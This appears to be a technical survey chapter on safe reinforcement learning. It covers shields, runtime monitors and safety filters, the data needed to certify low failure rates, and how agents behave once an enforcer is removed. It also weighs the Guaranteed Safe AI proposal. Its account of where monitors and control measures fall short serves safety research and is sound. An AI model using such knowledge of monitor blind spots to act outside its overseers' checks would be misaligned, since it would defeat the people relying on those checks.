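The response that takes the least work is to keep the model and detect when it fails. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) proposes such a method, called justified speculative control.

The designer starts with a model in differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. One part of the model lists the controller's options and their conditions, such as "accelerate if P₁ holds, or brake if P₂ holds". The other part uses differential equations to describe how the machine then moves. Using a theorem prover, the designer proves that the machine stays safe through any number of rounds of deciding and moving, whichever permitted option the controller takes in each round.

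Software then derives two monitors from the proved model. The controller monitor is the enforcer, which checks whether the condition for a proposed action holds. The model monitor compares the machine's last observed movement with what the equations allow. While the model monitor raises no alarm, the agent learns as usual among the permitted actions, and the proof covers every step. When it raises one, the agent gives up on efficiency and tries to learn a way back to the states that the model describes. This recovery is speculative. Fulton and Platzer prove that their way of building the knowledge into the learner preserves the safety guarantee, but that guarantee holds only relative to the model. They tested the method on a simple model of adaptive cruise control, where the agent kept the performance benefits of reinforcement learning.

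In the row of cells, a model monitor would compare each move with the table of outcomes. If the agent tries to stay in cell 2 and a gust pushes it to cell 4, the monitor raises an alarm while the agent is still alive. If the same gust comes when the agent tries to stay in cell 3, the alarm comes only once the agent is in cell 5, where it does not survive. The monitor can detect a wrong model only after something happens that the model rules out, so it is useful when the agent can survive the first such event.

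Returning to modelled states helps when a machine has left the conditions its designers anticipated, for example because another car cut in. It doesn't help on the row, because the model includes all of cells 0 to 4 but is wrong about each of them. An enforcer that returned to the old table after the alarm would permit the same fatal moves again.

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a controller monitor but no model monitor, so it would not detect the second cell of wind. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on the original framework. Its proof leaves some bounded quantities in the model open so that the shield can adjust them later. This would suit a designer who knew that gusts push the agent by one or two cells, but not which.

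### Planning against every model that fits the data

A designer can collect data in advance and build a shield that protects the agent under every environment model consistent with the data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute such a shield.

The method needs a safety formula, a limit p on the probability of ever violating it, and a sample of outcomes for each action in each state. From the sample, a program computes an interval for each transition probability using the Clopper–Pearson formula, a standard way to turn "k times out of n" into a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. These intervals define a robust MDP, which allows a range of transition probabilities for each action instead of fixing a single value for each transition.

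The computation is again a game. The agent picks actions, and an adversary picks the probabilities from within the intervals. Let β(s) be the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can secure from state s against the worst choice of the adversary. It is 1 in states where the violation has happened, and elsewhere

β(s) = minₐ max_P Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′),

where the maximum runs over all probabilities that the intervals allow. The designer can build a shield if β in the starting state is no greater than p.

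At runtime, the agent proposes action probabilities and budgets, much as in ProSh. Here the budget is a probability of violation that starts at p. The agent proposes a budget for each possible next state, which must be at least the value of β in that state. The shield accepts the proposal if the expected next budget, under the worst-case transition probabilities, does not exceed the current budget.

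The chain of four decisions from the previous section shows how more data can make the shield less restrictive. Action A is harmless, action B may lead to a bad state, and the risk limit for the whole run is 0.1. If the data place the risk of B between 0.05 and 0.15, the shield uses 0.15 and lets the agent take B at the first step with a probability of at most two thirds. Once more data narrow the interval to between 0.09 and 0.11, that maximum rises to 0.91.

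Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield accepts meets the limit under every model in the intervals. They also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the program computes β exactly, the agent can earn at least as much reward with the shield as with any policy that is safe under all those models. The true environment lies within the intervals with the chosen confidence, so accepted policies also meet the limit there with that confidence.

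The experiments used two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and PAC-MAN, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state and an overall confidence of 95%. With the smallest samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield met the limit, as on a slippery version of PAC-MAN. Where the program could build a robust shield, the agent stayed within the limit. Its reward was low with few samples but, as their number grew, approached that of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

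They also tried a shield that treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. It often earned a good reward but frequently broke the limit when samples were small or moderate, because it assigns zero probability to any outcome missing from the sample. An outcome with a probability of 5%, for example, fails to appear in ten tries about 60% of the time.

All this data came from a simulator. A simulator without two-cell gusts would supply thousands of samples and tight intervals around the wrong numbers.

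Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect samples cannot show that an outcome is impossible. If an outcome never appears in the data, the interval for its probability still reaches slightly above zero, however large the sample. In a task without an end, this makes the computation fail, because the adversary can use that small probability at every step until a violation is almost certain. The designer therefore has to assume either that she knows which transitions are possible or that she knows a minimum probability that every possible transition exceeds. In the row of cells, the first assumption means knowing whether two-cell gusts exist, which is what she got wrong.

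### What the evidence costs

How many tries does it take to show that an action is safe enough? If the action fails with probability q, independently each time, the probability of n tries without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 tries, n clean tries must be so improbable at q = 0.001 that they would happen at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

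That makes 2,995 tries without a single failure. One failure along the way raises the number to about 4,700.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tries needed | Time at one try per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 5.7 years |

A failure rate of one in 1,000 is not especially safe either, because an agent that takes such an action 1,000 times has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

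The figure of 2,995 is for one action in one state. All of a shield's intervals must be right at once, so each must be far more reliable than 95%. The robust method above allows for up to 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 transitions in the row of cells and divides the permitted 5% error among them. If an outcome never appears, it then takes about 8,400 tries to get the upper end of its interval below 0.001. Even in this example, where wind is the only disturbance, testing three actions in each of the five safe cells would take about 125,000 tries.

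The number of tries needed also depends on the formula. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound that many methods use, does not get tighter when the observed failure frequency is zero, so it would take about 1.8 million tries to show that the failure rate of a single action is below 0.001.

On a real machine, the shield may prevent the agent from gathering the evidence that would show whether an action is safe. Before the agent first tries an action, the data are compatible with any failure rate up to 100%, so a cautious shield blocks the action, just as it would block one that has often gone wrong. The agent then never takes the action, the data never change, and the shield keeps blocking it even if it is harmless.

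### Learning the model from behind the shield

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, encountered this circular problem when they tried to avoid using a simulator that can be set to any state. They assume that the designer knows each action's possible outcomes but not their probabilities. The agent gathers data as it learns, and the shield changes with the data.

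The shield permits an action if the agent can still stay safe over the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action meets this threshold, the shield permits those whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

1. Every 1,000 episodes, a program re-estimates the transition probabilities from all transitions so far and computes a new shield.
2. At each step, with probability 0.95, the agent takes the best action that the shield permits.
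3. Otherwise it takes an action at random from the full set, including those that the shield forbids.
4. The outcome updates both the agent's value estimates and the count of transitions.

The third step breaks the circular dependence by switching the enforcer off for one decision in twenty. As an alternative, Brorholt and colleagues tried applying the shield to random actions too. The agent then generally stopped exploring once the shield had found one admissible route, and in two of the five environments it missed better routes.

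This kind of exploration is slow as well as dangerous. With three actions, as in the row of cells, the agent tries a particular forbidden action on about 1.7% of its visits to a cell, so collecting 2,995 tries would take around 180,000 visits.

A designer can also make the shield less cautious. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action. An optimistic one uses the lower end and permits the action until new data raise that end above 20%. Optimism lets the agent explore, but the agent then learns partly by violating the constraint. Of the three estimators that Brorholt and colleagues compare, only one gives intervals with a statistical guarantee after finitely many samples, and it needs the most data. Their standard setting uses another estimator, so its results are purely empirical, although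 the experiments are unusually thorough, with 21 configurations and 100 repetitions of each.

The loss of reward from not knowing the model is clearest in the "gravity" environment, where the agent collects rewards near a well that may drag it in. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes and earned a reward of 30.35. A shield computed from the true probabilities reduced the unsafe episodes to 4.5%, with a reward of 19.86. The adaptive shield was about as safe, at 3.9%, but the agent earned only 8.27.

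Caution about unfamiliar options did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the policy trained with the standard adaptive shield was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The agent had found a mediocre route early and flown it often, so the intervals along it were narrow and the route looked fairly safe. Better routes had wide intervals because the agent had hardly flown them, so the shield kept the agent on the mediocre route.

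The effects of the settings also vary between environments. In the gravity environment, updating the shield every 250 episodes gave a policy with no measurable risk and a reward of −2.32, while updating it every 2,000 gave 8.2% unsafe episodes and a reward of 12.92. In another environment, where an ant has to avoid a predator, the most frequent updates gave the worst reward and more unsafe episodes than updating every 1,000 episodes. In a third, the agent chooses between two roads of 100 steps. A shield that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer let it take the riskier road, with 40.1% unsafe episodes, and one that looked 100 steps ahead kept it on the safe road. A designer would need to know a good deal about the environment to choose good settings, but the method is meant for designers who lack that knowledge. Each update also changes the decision problem that the agent faces, so a proof that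 the learner converges under a fixed enforcer doesn't apply until the updates stop.

Another way to reduce the data needed is to use experience in one state to estimate transitions in similar states. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. In the paper's experiment, 108 features cover a grid of 6,000 states with three actions each, so the program estimates 108 weights, while a table would need separate counts for 18,000 state-action combinations.

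They look for a set of states from which the agent can remain in the set for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. For each state x and action u, a regression gives an estimate of the probability of remaining in the set, and the program subtracts a margin:

lower bound = estimate(x, u) − b · σ(x, u).

Here σ is large where the data contain few examples similar to x and u, and b depends on the confidence required. In the simplest case, N = 1, the program starts with all states that the constraint allows and removes those in which no action has a lower bound of at least 1 − ε. It repeats this on the remaining states until there are none left to remove. The shield permits the actions whose bound is high enough.

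A search of this kind tends to settle on sets that happen to look good on the data it uses. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use one part of the data to find the set and a fresh part, gathered independently, to check it. They prove that a set that passes this check has the required property, except with a small probability that the designer chooses.

Their proof requires a policy for gathering the checking data that does not depend on the learner or the current shield, because otherwise the two parts would not be independent. The improved shield therefore cannot protect the runs that check its successor. The designer could protect those runs with the original shield, which she fixed in advance, but it keeps the agent inside the original set, where there is little to learn about a larger one. The method also needs the original set, and safe actions for it, before learning starts.

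The experiment used a version of the MountainCar benchmark, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A run counted as fully safe if the car never left the permitted range of positions and speeds during training. With deep Q-learning, the shield raised the number of fully safe runs from 9 of 30 to 30 of 30, and the number that reached the goal from 23 to 28. With a second algorithm, SARSA, safety improved by the same amount, but the number of runs that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20, probably because the shield limits the speed the car needs to climb the hill.

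Thirty safe runs are still compatible with an unsafe-run rate of up to 9.5%, by the same calculation as in the table. Hashimoto and colleagues also set the safety margin with a tuning parameter instead of the theoretical value, so the experiment supports the practical method more than the theorem.

### Repairing an assumption after it breaks

Better probability estimates don't help if the enforcer's list of possible outcomes is wrong. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues change that list.

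Some shields are built from specifications in GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic for which a program can compute a strategy in polynomial time. A GR(1) specification has the form "if the environment keeps these assumptions, the system keeps these guarantees", so its assumptions are an explicit model of the environment. In one example, the system controls a pump in a mine. The guarantees are that the pump runs after high water and stays off after methane, since pumping could then cause an explosion. The assumptions are that two steps of pumping clear the high water, and that high water and methane never occur together. If they do occur together, the two guarantees contradict each other and the shield has no defined behaviour.

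The repair starts when a checker detects that the environment has broken an assumption, and the agent pauses. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. A second program tests whether some strategy can still keep all the guarantees. If none can, the second program works out how the environment could force a violation, and the first program uses this to weaken the guarantees as well. A new shield then replaces the old one. For the mine, the repair drops the assumption about water and methane and changes the first guarantee to "after high water without methane, the pump runs".

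Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired assumptions fit the observed events, that the new assumptions and guarantees are no stronger than the old ones, and that a strategy exists for the new specification. The proof does not limit how weak the assumptions and guarantees can become. The search tries the smallest changes first, but as a last resort it can replace a guarantee with one that is always true and so forbids nothing.

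In the row of cells, the first two-cell gust would start a repair. No strategy can keep the agent out of cell 5 when such gusts occur, so the program would have to weaken the rule against entering it. The shield would then work, but it would enforce a weaker constraint than the original. In the mine, somebody also had to decide that an explosion is worse than a flood, because the events alone don't determine which guarantee to give up. An engineer can at least see what changed from the record of the repair, but not from a new table of probabilities.

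In the mine experiment, the agents trained while the assumption held, and the environment broke it afterwards. A fixed shield with both guarantees had a success rate of 100% in training and 0% after the change. The adaptive shield's rate was 100% in both phases, with slightly less reward (−765 against −747). Two methods that train the agent to respect a cost limit, without blocking any actions, also succeeded in training, but their success rate fell to 1% afterwards. Success here means keeping the repaired guarantees, so an agent that let the water rise while methane was present would have counted as successful.

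The second experiment used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine has to rescue divers before its oxygen runs out. The tank holds 64 units and normally loses one per step, but in the test it lost two per step once the level had fallen to 48. The repair kept the rule against running out of oxygen and dropped two of the obligations to rescue divers. The submarine never ran out of oxygen with the adaptive shield, but almost always did with the fixed one.

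The change came early enough for the method to work. From the greatest depth, the submarine needs 23 steps to surface, and 48 units last 24 steps at the faster rate. If the faster rate had begun at 40 units, the old shield would still have let the submarine go to the bottom, and no repair could have brought it back. Like Fulton and Platzer, Georgescu and colleagues detect a wrong assumption by watching it fail, so they depend just as much on surviving the first failure. Some assumptions, such as "the methane always clears eventually", never visibly fail, and for these the checker can only warn that the wait has been long.

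### Resting the safety of AI on a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes building AI systems in general around three components that a shield has on a small scale: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which supplies a proof, which anyone can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The approach is attractive because the proof would hold even if nobody understood the system's inner workings.

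One objection is that nobody can write such a model for an open environment. The effects of an AI system that advises people or writes software depend on what millions of people then do, and there is no list of possible outcomes to start from. Each method in this section started from a known transition graph, a minimum probability, a set of features, or formulas over a handful of variables. The largest environment in Brorholt and colleagues' experiments has 2,000 states. A capable planner makes this problem worse because it searches for the highest-scoring plans among those the model classifies as safe, and the model will be wrong about some of them.

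One reply is that a world model, like a shield's model, can be coarse as long as it is conservative. This works where safety depends on a few measurable quantities, such as the wind around a delivery drone. Where safety depends on how people react, if the model allows for everything they might do, the system can do very little, as with the two-cell gusts. A more modest version of the proposal therefore confines the system to tasks with narrow interfaces, such as running a pump or a power grid, where engineers already have usable models.

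Another response is to monitor the model and switch to a simple safe controller when the model fails. This requires that the failure be detected in time and that the fallback be safe without the model. A car can often pull over, but the equivalent is much less clear for a system whose advice people have already followed.

Defenders can also point out that the alternatives rely on models too. Anyone who relies on testing assumes that the world after deployment will resemble the tests, usually without writing the assumption down. Fulton and Platzer argue in *Safe AI for CPS* that autonomous machines have become too complex for testing alone to establish their safety, and that proofs reduce the testing needed by ruling out large classes of errors at design time. The table of failure-free trials supports their claim about testing. It also limits what a proof can add, because the probabilities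 in a world model must be estimated, and for rare disasters that takes as many trials as testing would. The proposal looks sound for machines in bounded settings, and parts of it already work, but its supporters have yet to show a world model for general-purpose systems that is both safe to rely on and broad enough to be useful.

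## What the agent can achieve with the enforcer, and without it

Many researchers expect even a correct enforcer, with the right constraint and environment model, to hinder learning and leave the agent with a worse policy than it could have had. The agent may also make mistakes once the enforcer is removed, because it may not have learned to avoid them if they never had consequences.

Enforcement may reduce an agent's performance. Könighofer and colleagues note in their 2025 article that visiting unsafe states can help an agent to generalise, so a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best policy. Control engineers also see a problem called chattering, in which a controller designed without regard to the safety filter repeatedly commands the machine to cross a limit, the filter blocks each command, and the machine jerks back and forth.

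Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much a safety filter reduced the score of a simulated quadrotor drone that had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. They set position limits 5% smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow it exactly without breaking them. A perfect flight would have earned 250 points. An agent trained without a filter earned 222 points when tested without one and 200 when tested with one. An agent trained with the filter, a penalty for triggering it and safe starting positions earned 214 with the filter on. Much of the loss therefore came from adding the filter only after training. The filter may not be responsible for the remaining 8 points, because the unfiltered agent broke the limits while earning its 222.

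The constraint and its enforcement are separate possible sources of lost reward. The constraint reduces reward if the best safe policy earns less than the best policy overall, and this loss applies to every safe agent, however it learned. Enforcement adds a further loss only if the agent ends up earning less than the best safe policy.

Suppose that in the row of six cells the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in cell 4, the wind blows with probability 0.1, and a fall into cell 5 ends the run without a penalty. The discount factor is 0.9. An unconstrained agent in cell 3 does best to move right and then stay in cell 4 until the wind blows it into cell 5, which gives an expected return of about 4.7. An agent that must never enter cell 5 can only stay in cell 3, wait for the wind to carry it into cell 4, and then move left again. Each of its steps ends in cell 4 with probability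 0.1, so its expected return is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The constraint lowers the return by 3.7, and no learning method can recover that loss. The question for enforcement is whether an agent that learns behind an enforcer can still achieve the full return of 1.

### The filtered decision problem

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that, if the enforcer is permissive enough, an agent using it can achieve the highest expected return of any policy that has zero probability of ever entering a failure state.

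Write Ω for the safe set, and call an action safe if all its possible outcomes lie in Ω. A perfect filter is a function φ that takes the current state s and the proposed action a, and returns the executed action, with two properties for every s in Ω:

- φ(s, a) is safe, whatever a is.
- φ(s, a) = a if a is already safe.

The most permissive shield from the first section has both properties when a designer uses it to replace unsafe actions. The definition doesn't specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one.

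The filtered MDP treats the filter as part of the environment. Its states are those in Ω, its actions are all the original ones, and its transitions and rewards are

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

In this problem, an agent that proposes "right" in cell 4 ends up in cell 3 or, if the wind blows, back in cell 4. It doesn't need to know that a filter exists, because no proposal is fatal.

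The theorem has three parts:

1. Safe learning: whatever policies the agent tries during training, it never leaves Ω.
2. Convergence: a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
3. Optimality: if a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered MDP, then that policy and the filter together come within ε of the best return of any safe policy in the original problem.

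Apart from some technical conditions, the theorem assumes that Ω is not empty, that every training episode starts in it, that rewards are bounded, and that a perfect filter exists. The transition probabilities, the rewards and the filter must not change over time.

Learning is safe because, by the definition of the filter, every executed action leads back into Ω. The filtered MDP is an ordinary MDP with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards, so any existing convergence proof applies to it after substituting P_φ and r_φ for P and r.

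For optimality, Oh and colleagues compare the equations that define the best achievable value V(s) from each state, known as Bellman equations. In the filtered MDP the equation is

V(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) V(s′) ],

and in the original problem with the constraint it is

V(s) = max over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) never returns an unsafe action, and it returns each safe action at least once, when the agent proposes it. In cell 3, the proposals left, stay and right produce only left and stay, the two actions the constraint permits there. The two maxima are therefore equal, and because γ is less than 1, the equation has only one bounded solution. A policy in the filtered MDP leads to the same executed actions and rewards as that policy with the filter in the original problem, so a shortfall of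 ε is the same in both.

The result is not very surprising, because a perfect filter by definition removes only actions that no safe policy could use. It is still useful for diagnosis, because if an agent behind an enforcer performs worse than the best safe policy, either an assumption of the theorem has failed or the algorithm did not converge.

### Enforcers that are too strict or keep changing

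If the designer of the shield for the row closes cell 4 as well as cell 5, the shield permits left or stay in cell 2 and only left in cell 3. The agent still learns safely and its algorithm still converges, but its return is 0 instead of 1. The proof fails at the comparison of the two maxima, because φ(s, a) no longer ranges over all the safe actions.

This limitation is serious because most remedies for a wrong environment model, such as robust shields and conservative models, make the enforcer stricter. A perfect filter requires a list of every possible outcome and no impossible ones.

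The delivery drone of Könighofer and colleagues received less reward with a zero-risk shield than with two shields that allowed a small risk. This does not contradict the theorem, because the three shields enforce different constraints. The detour around the buildings may have been the best route available at zero risk, in which case the constraint itself explains the lower reward. Without a shield, the drone settled on the shortest and narrowest path, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building, and received less reward than with the shields that allowed a small risk. It could have flown the same routes as the drones with those shields, but it did not learn to. Enforcement therefore improved the result in that comparison, although the theorem does not cover shields that allow some risk.

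The theorem also excludes enforcers that change during training. For example, the strict shield on the row might replace a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, and reopen cell 4 after a while. Before cell 4 reopens, an agent that proposes "right" in cell 3 moves left. Afterwards, the same proposal makes it stay, so the wind may carry it to the reward. An agent that has stopped exploring by then may never discover this. Könighofer and colleagues state the same condition for shields, but they also suggest relaxing a shield's risk threshold as the agent becomes more proficient. Relaxing the threshold may be good engineering, but the convergence guarantee holds only if the agent still explores enough after the last change.

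A shield whose decisions depend on past events causes a similar difficulty. The water-tank shield tracks how long ago the valve moved, so it sometimes allows and sometimes blocks the same action at the same water level. An agent that observes only the water level cannot tell why. The designer can solve this by adding the shield's internal state to the agent's observations.

The theorem covers only the end result of learning, and the filter doesn't provide a convergence proof for an algorithm that lacks one. In the experiments, agents mostly learned faster with enforcement. In another test by Könighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone shared its airspace with a second drone, and the shield was designed on the assumption that the second drone was trying to collide with the first. The shielded agent never collided and converged in a fraction of the time that the unshielded agent needed to reach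 a similar reward.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, give a simple reason for such results. An agent can learn from a reward only after receiving one, and a shield can keep it from crashing before then. In one of their tasks, an agent has to leave a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it is. Acting at random, it crashed after about 12 steps on average. When it acted at random behind a shield, it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. The shield made little difference in another task, where it rarely blocked anything.

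An agent can learn from fewer interactions with its environment and still need more computing time. In the drone study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the agent with all the training changes needed 2.5 times fewer interactions to pass 200 points, but each training step took about five times as long to compute.

### Tests on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their claims in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. The robot is a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, it has to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or the surrounding square wall. In the Circle task, it has to drive as fast as possible along the edge of a circle without crossing a wall.

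They could not compute a perfect filter, because exact methods work only up to about six dimensions and the car's observations have 72 in one task and 40 in the other. Instead, they trained a fallback policy that tries to keep the car safe, and a neural network that estimates whether the policy can do so. They built two filters from the policy and the network.

The value-based filter uses the network to predict whether the proposed action is safe, and switches to the fallback policy if the prediction is unsafe. Since the network makes errors, this filter does not guarantee safety. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allows the action only if the simulated car stops, which is a safe state in these tasks. Errors in the networks can make this filter too strict but not unsafe, as long as the simulation is accurate.

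The filtered agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm. The baselines were SAC without a filter and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the average cost of violations. Oh and colleagues ran each method five times with different random seeds.

With the rollout-based filter, there were no violations in any run of either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline, CPO or unfiltered SAC. CPO had the most violations in Goal, and unfiltered SAC had the most in Circle. In Goal, the filtered agents matched the final return of unfiltered SAC, while CPO needed much longer training to catch up. In Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and ended with a clearly higher return than all the others, including CPO after its extra training. Oh and colleagues think this is because driving fast near the wall makes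 crashes likely, so the filter prevented much wasted exploration.

These results are good evidence that a filter need not hurt learning. They are weaker evidence for optimality, because nobody knows the return of the best safe policy in either task, and the Circle result suggests that the baselines fell well short of it. SAC without a filter had no explicit constraint, but it still had an incentive to avoid violations, because a violation ended the episode and with it all further reward. CPO used smaller networks, with layers of 64 units instead of 256. For the value-based filter, Oh and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations, which somewhat overstates its performance.

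The violation counts also leave out the filter's own training. The fallback policy trained for two million steps, compared with 100,000 for the Goal task and 150,000 for Circle, and it presumably crashed many times. "Zero violations during training" therefore applies to a car that already had a filter from a simulator. However, one filter can serve any number of tasks as long as the car and the hazards stay the same.

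### Taking the enforcer away

The theorem applies only to a policy combined with its filter. The same policy can behave very differently without the filter, as the row of cells with its reward in cell 4 shows. Suppose the shield replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, so that "right" becomes "stay" in cell 3 and "left" in cell 4. The policy "always propose right" is then optimal, because it takes the agent out of cells 0 and 1 as fast as possible, and from cells 2, 3 and 4 every step ends in cell 4 with probability 0.1, the most that any safe policy can achieve. Without the shield, the same policy takes the agent from cell 0 into cell 5 in at most five steps.

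Another policy proposes right in cells 0 to 2, stay in cell 3 and left in cell 4. It earns the same return with the shield and is still safe without it. Since the reward doesn't distinguish between the two policies, which one the agent learns depends on the algorithm and chance.

Several groups have trained agents with an enforcer and then switched it off. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, used a simple strategy game in which a worker gathers resources. The agent first selects a unit by its position on the map, and most positions hold no unit that can take orders. The enforcer was a mask that hid these positions during training. The trained agent earned 40 points on every map with the mask on. With the mask off, it earned 33.5 points on the smallest map (4 × 4 cells), 25.9 on the next (10 × 10), and about 17 on the two largest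 (16 × 16 and 24 × 24), averaged over four runs.

This loss is fairly mild only because the game ignores invalid actions. On the 24 × 24 map, about 150 of the agent's 200 actions selected an invalid position. Only about 2 of the 576 positions were valid, so the agent had still learned a good deal about which units to select. But if every invalid selection had been fatal, an agent with that error rate would have survived ten steps about once in a million tries.

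Huang and Ontañón's analysis of masking helps explain the errors. A policy network gives each action a score, and the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to its score. Masking replaces the scores of forbidden actions with a large negative number before the agent chooses. When the agent learns from the result, the update does not change the original score of a masked action.

Take four actions A, B, C and D that all start with a score of 1, and let C be forbidden. Suppose that training raises A to 4 and lowers B and D to −0.5, while C stays at 1. With the mask, the agent chooses A 98% of the time. Without it, the agent chooses C 4.6% of the time, and B and D only 1% each. The forbidden action has become its second choice, because training pushed down the permitted alternatives and left C alone. An agent that visited this state 100 times would take C at least once with a probability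 of 99%. (In a real network the actions share weights, so the score of C would drift, though not in any reliable direction.)

Training without a mask doesn't solve this. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), updates that make invalid actions less likely also suppress valid actions in states the agent has not visited yet, because the weights are shared.

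The agent in the strategy game had finished learning when it lost the mask, but Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning without the shield. In six grid tasks where the agent sees only part of its surroundings, they switched off the shield after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. In one version they switched it off all at once. In the other, the probability that the shield acted fell gradually from 1 to 0, so the agent met the consequences of forbidden actions a few at a time.

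| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

These are averages over the six tasks for a basic learning algorithm called REINFORCE. Fading the shield out worked very well. Carr and colleagues write in their abstract that agents "remain safe" after learning with a shield, which slightly overstates the results in the table, since the agents still broke the constraint occasionally. The 27 violations during learning would be far too many if each one wrecked a machine.

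In the drone study, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested trained agents without the filter, as Huang and Ontañón did without the mask, but they had also penalised each agent during training whenever the filter corrected it. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the return fell from 213 points with the filter to 11 without it, and with a weight of 1 it fell from 214 to 31. With weights of 10 and 100, the return without the filter was still 211 and 202. Even these agents broke the constraints once the filter was off, although less often, so their high returns did not show that the filter was unnecessary.

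In the more recent *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used a filter while training a humanoid robot in simulation to avoid obstacles and climb stairs. The filter uses a control barrier function, which measures the robot's safety margin and is zero at the edge of the safe set. It corrects any movement that would use up too large a share of the remaining margin in one step, and an extra reward term teaches the agent to propose movements that need no correction. After training, the real robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter.

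The demonstration is impressive, but the paper's proof covers movements that satisfy the barrier condition, and nobody has proved that the policy's own movements always satisfy it. By the calculation in the previous section, Yang and colleagues would need 2,995 climbs without a fall to show with 95% confidence that the unfiltered robot falls on fewer than one staircase in 1,000.

### Why the results differ

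How an agent behaves without the enforcer depends largely on whether it had a reason to avoid forbidden actions. The masked agents in the strategy game had none, and neither did the grid agents while their shield was on. The drone's reason was weak or strong depending on the penalty, and its results varied accordingly. The humanoid's extra reward term gave it a reason. An agent that had no such reason during training can acquire one later, as the grid agents did, but only by taking forbidden actions and experiencing the consequences.

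The studies also measured different things. Huang and Ontañón reported points and wasted actions in a game where mistakes are harmless. Carr and colleagues counted violations. The drone study measured both points and violations. At the highest penalty weight, its agent scored almost as many points without the filter as with it, but still committed violations. For a hard safety constraint, only the violations matter, and in all three studies that counted errors after removing the enforcer, every agent made some.

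The agent's performance also depends on how many of its possible choices are invalid. In the strategy game, it did worse on larger maps, where a higher share of positions was invalid. This suggests that agents may also do worse in large systems, although four maps in one game are weak evidence.

### Keeping the enforcer on

The enforcer can stay in place after training. Oh and colleagues recommend deploying each policy with the filter it trained with, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their work with a drone. Relying on the enforcer may even improve an agent's performance. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes agents that choose both a control command and how long to wait before the next one. With a shield, they needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps per episode than without one, because the shield made long waits possible.

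This seems right as a default, but there are reasons to remove an enforcer. Carr and colleagues mention that a shield may be overly cautious and that it complicates the formal analysis of the trained network. Loosening an overly cautious shield is better than removing it, unless the forbidden states are merely undesirable, which is the case they have in mind. Yang and colleagues point out that humanoid robots have little computing power to spare and only noisy estimates of their own state. Limited computing power is a good reason to look for a filter that needs less computation, and perhaps to do without one if none is fast enough. Noisy estimates weaken the case for the filter, but the unfiltered policy relies on the same sensors.

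Keeping the enforcer on is also not the same as having it always work. Software crashes, sensors fail, and the environment can do something that the model excludes. Suppose the shield on the row misses one step in 1,000 at random. An agent that always proposes right spends about 90% of its time in cell 3 and 10% in cell 4. If the shield misses a step, the agent falls from cell 4 for certain and from cell 3 if the wind blows, so the probability of a fall is

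0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

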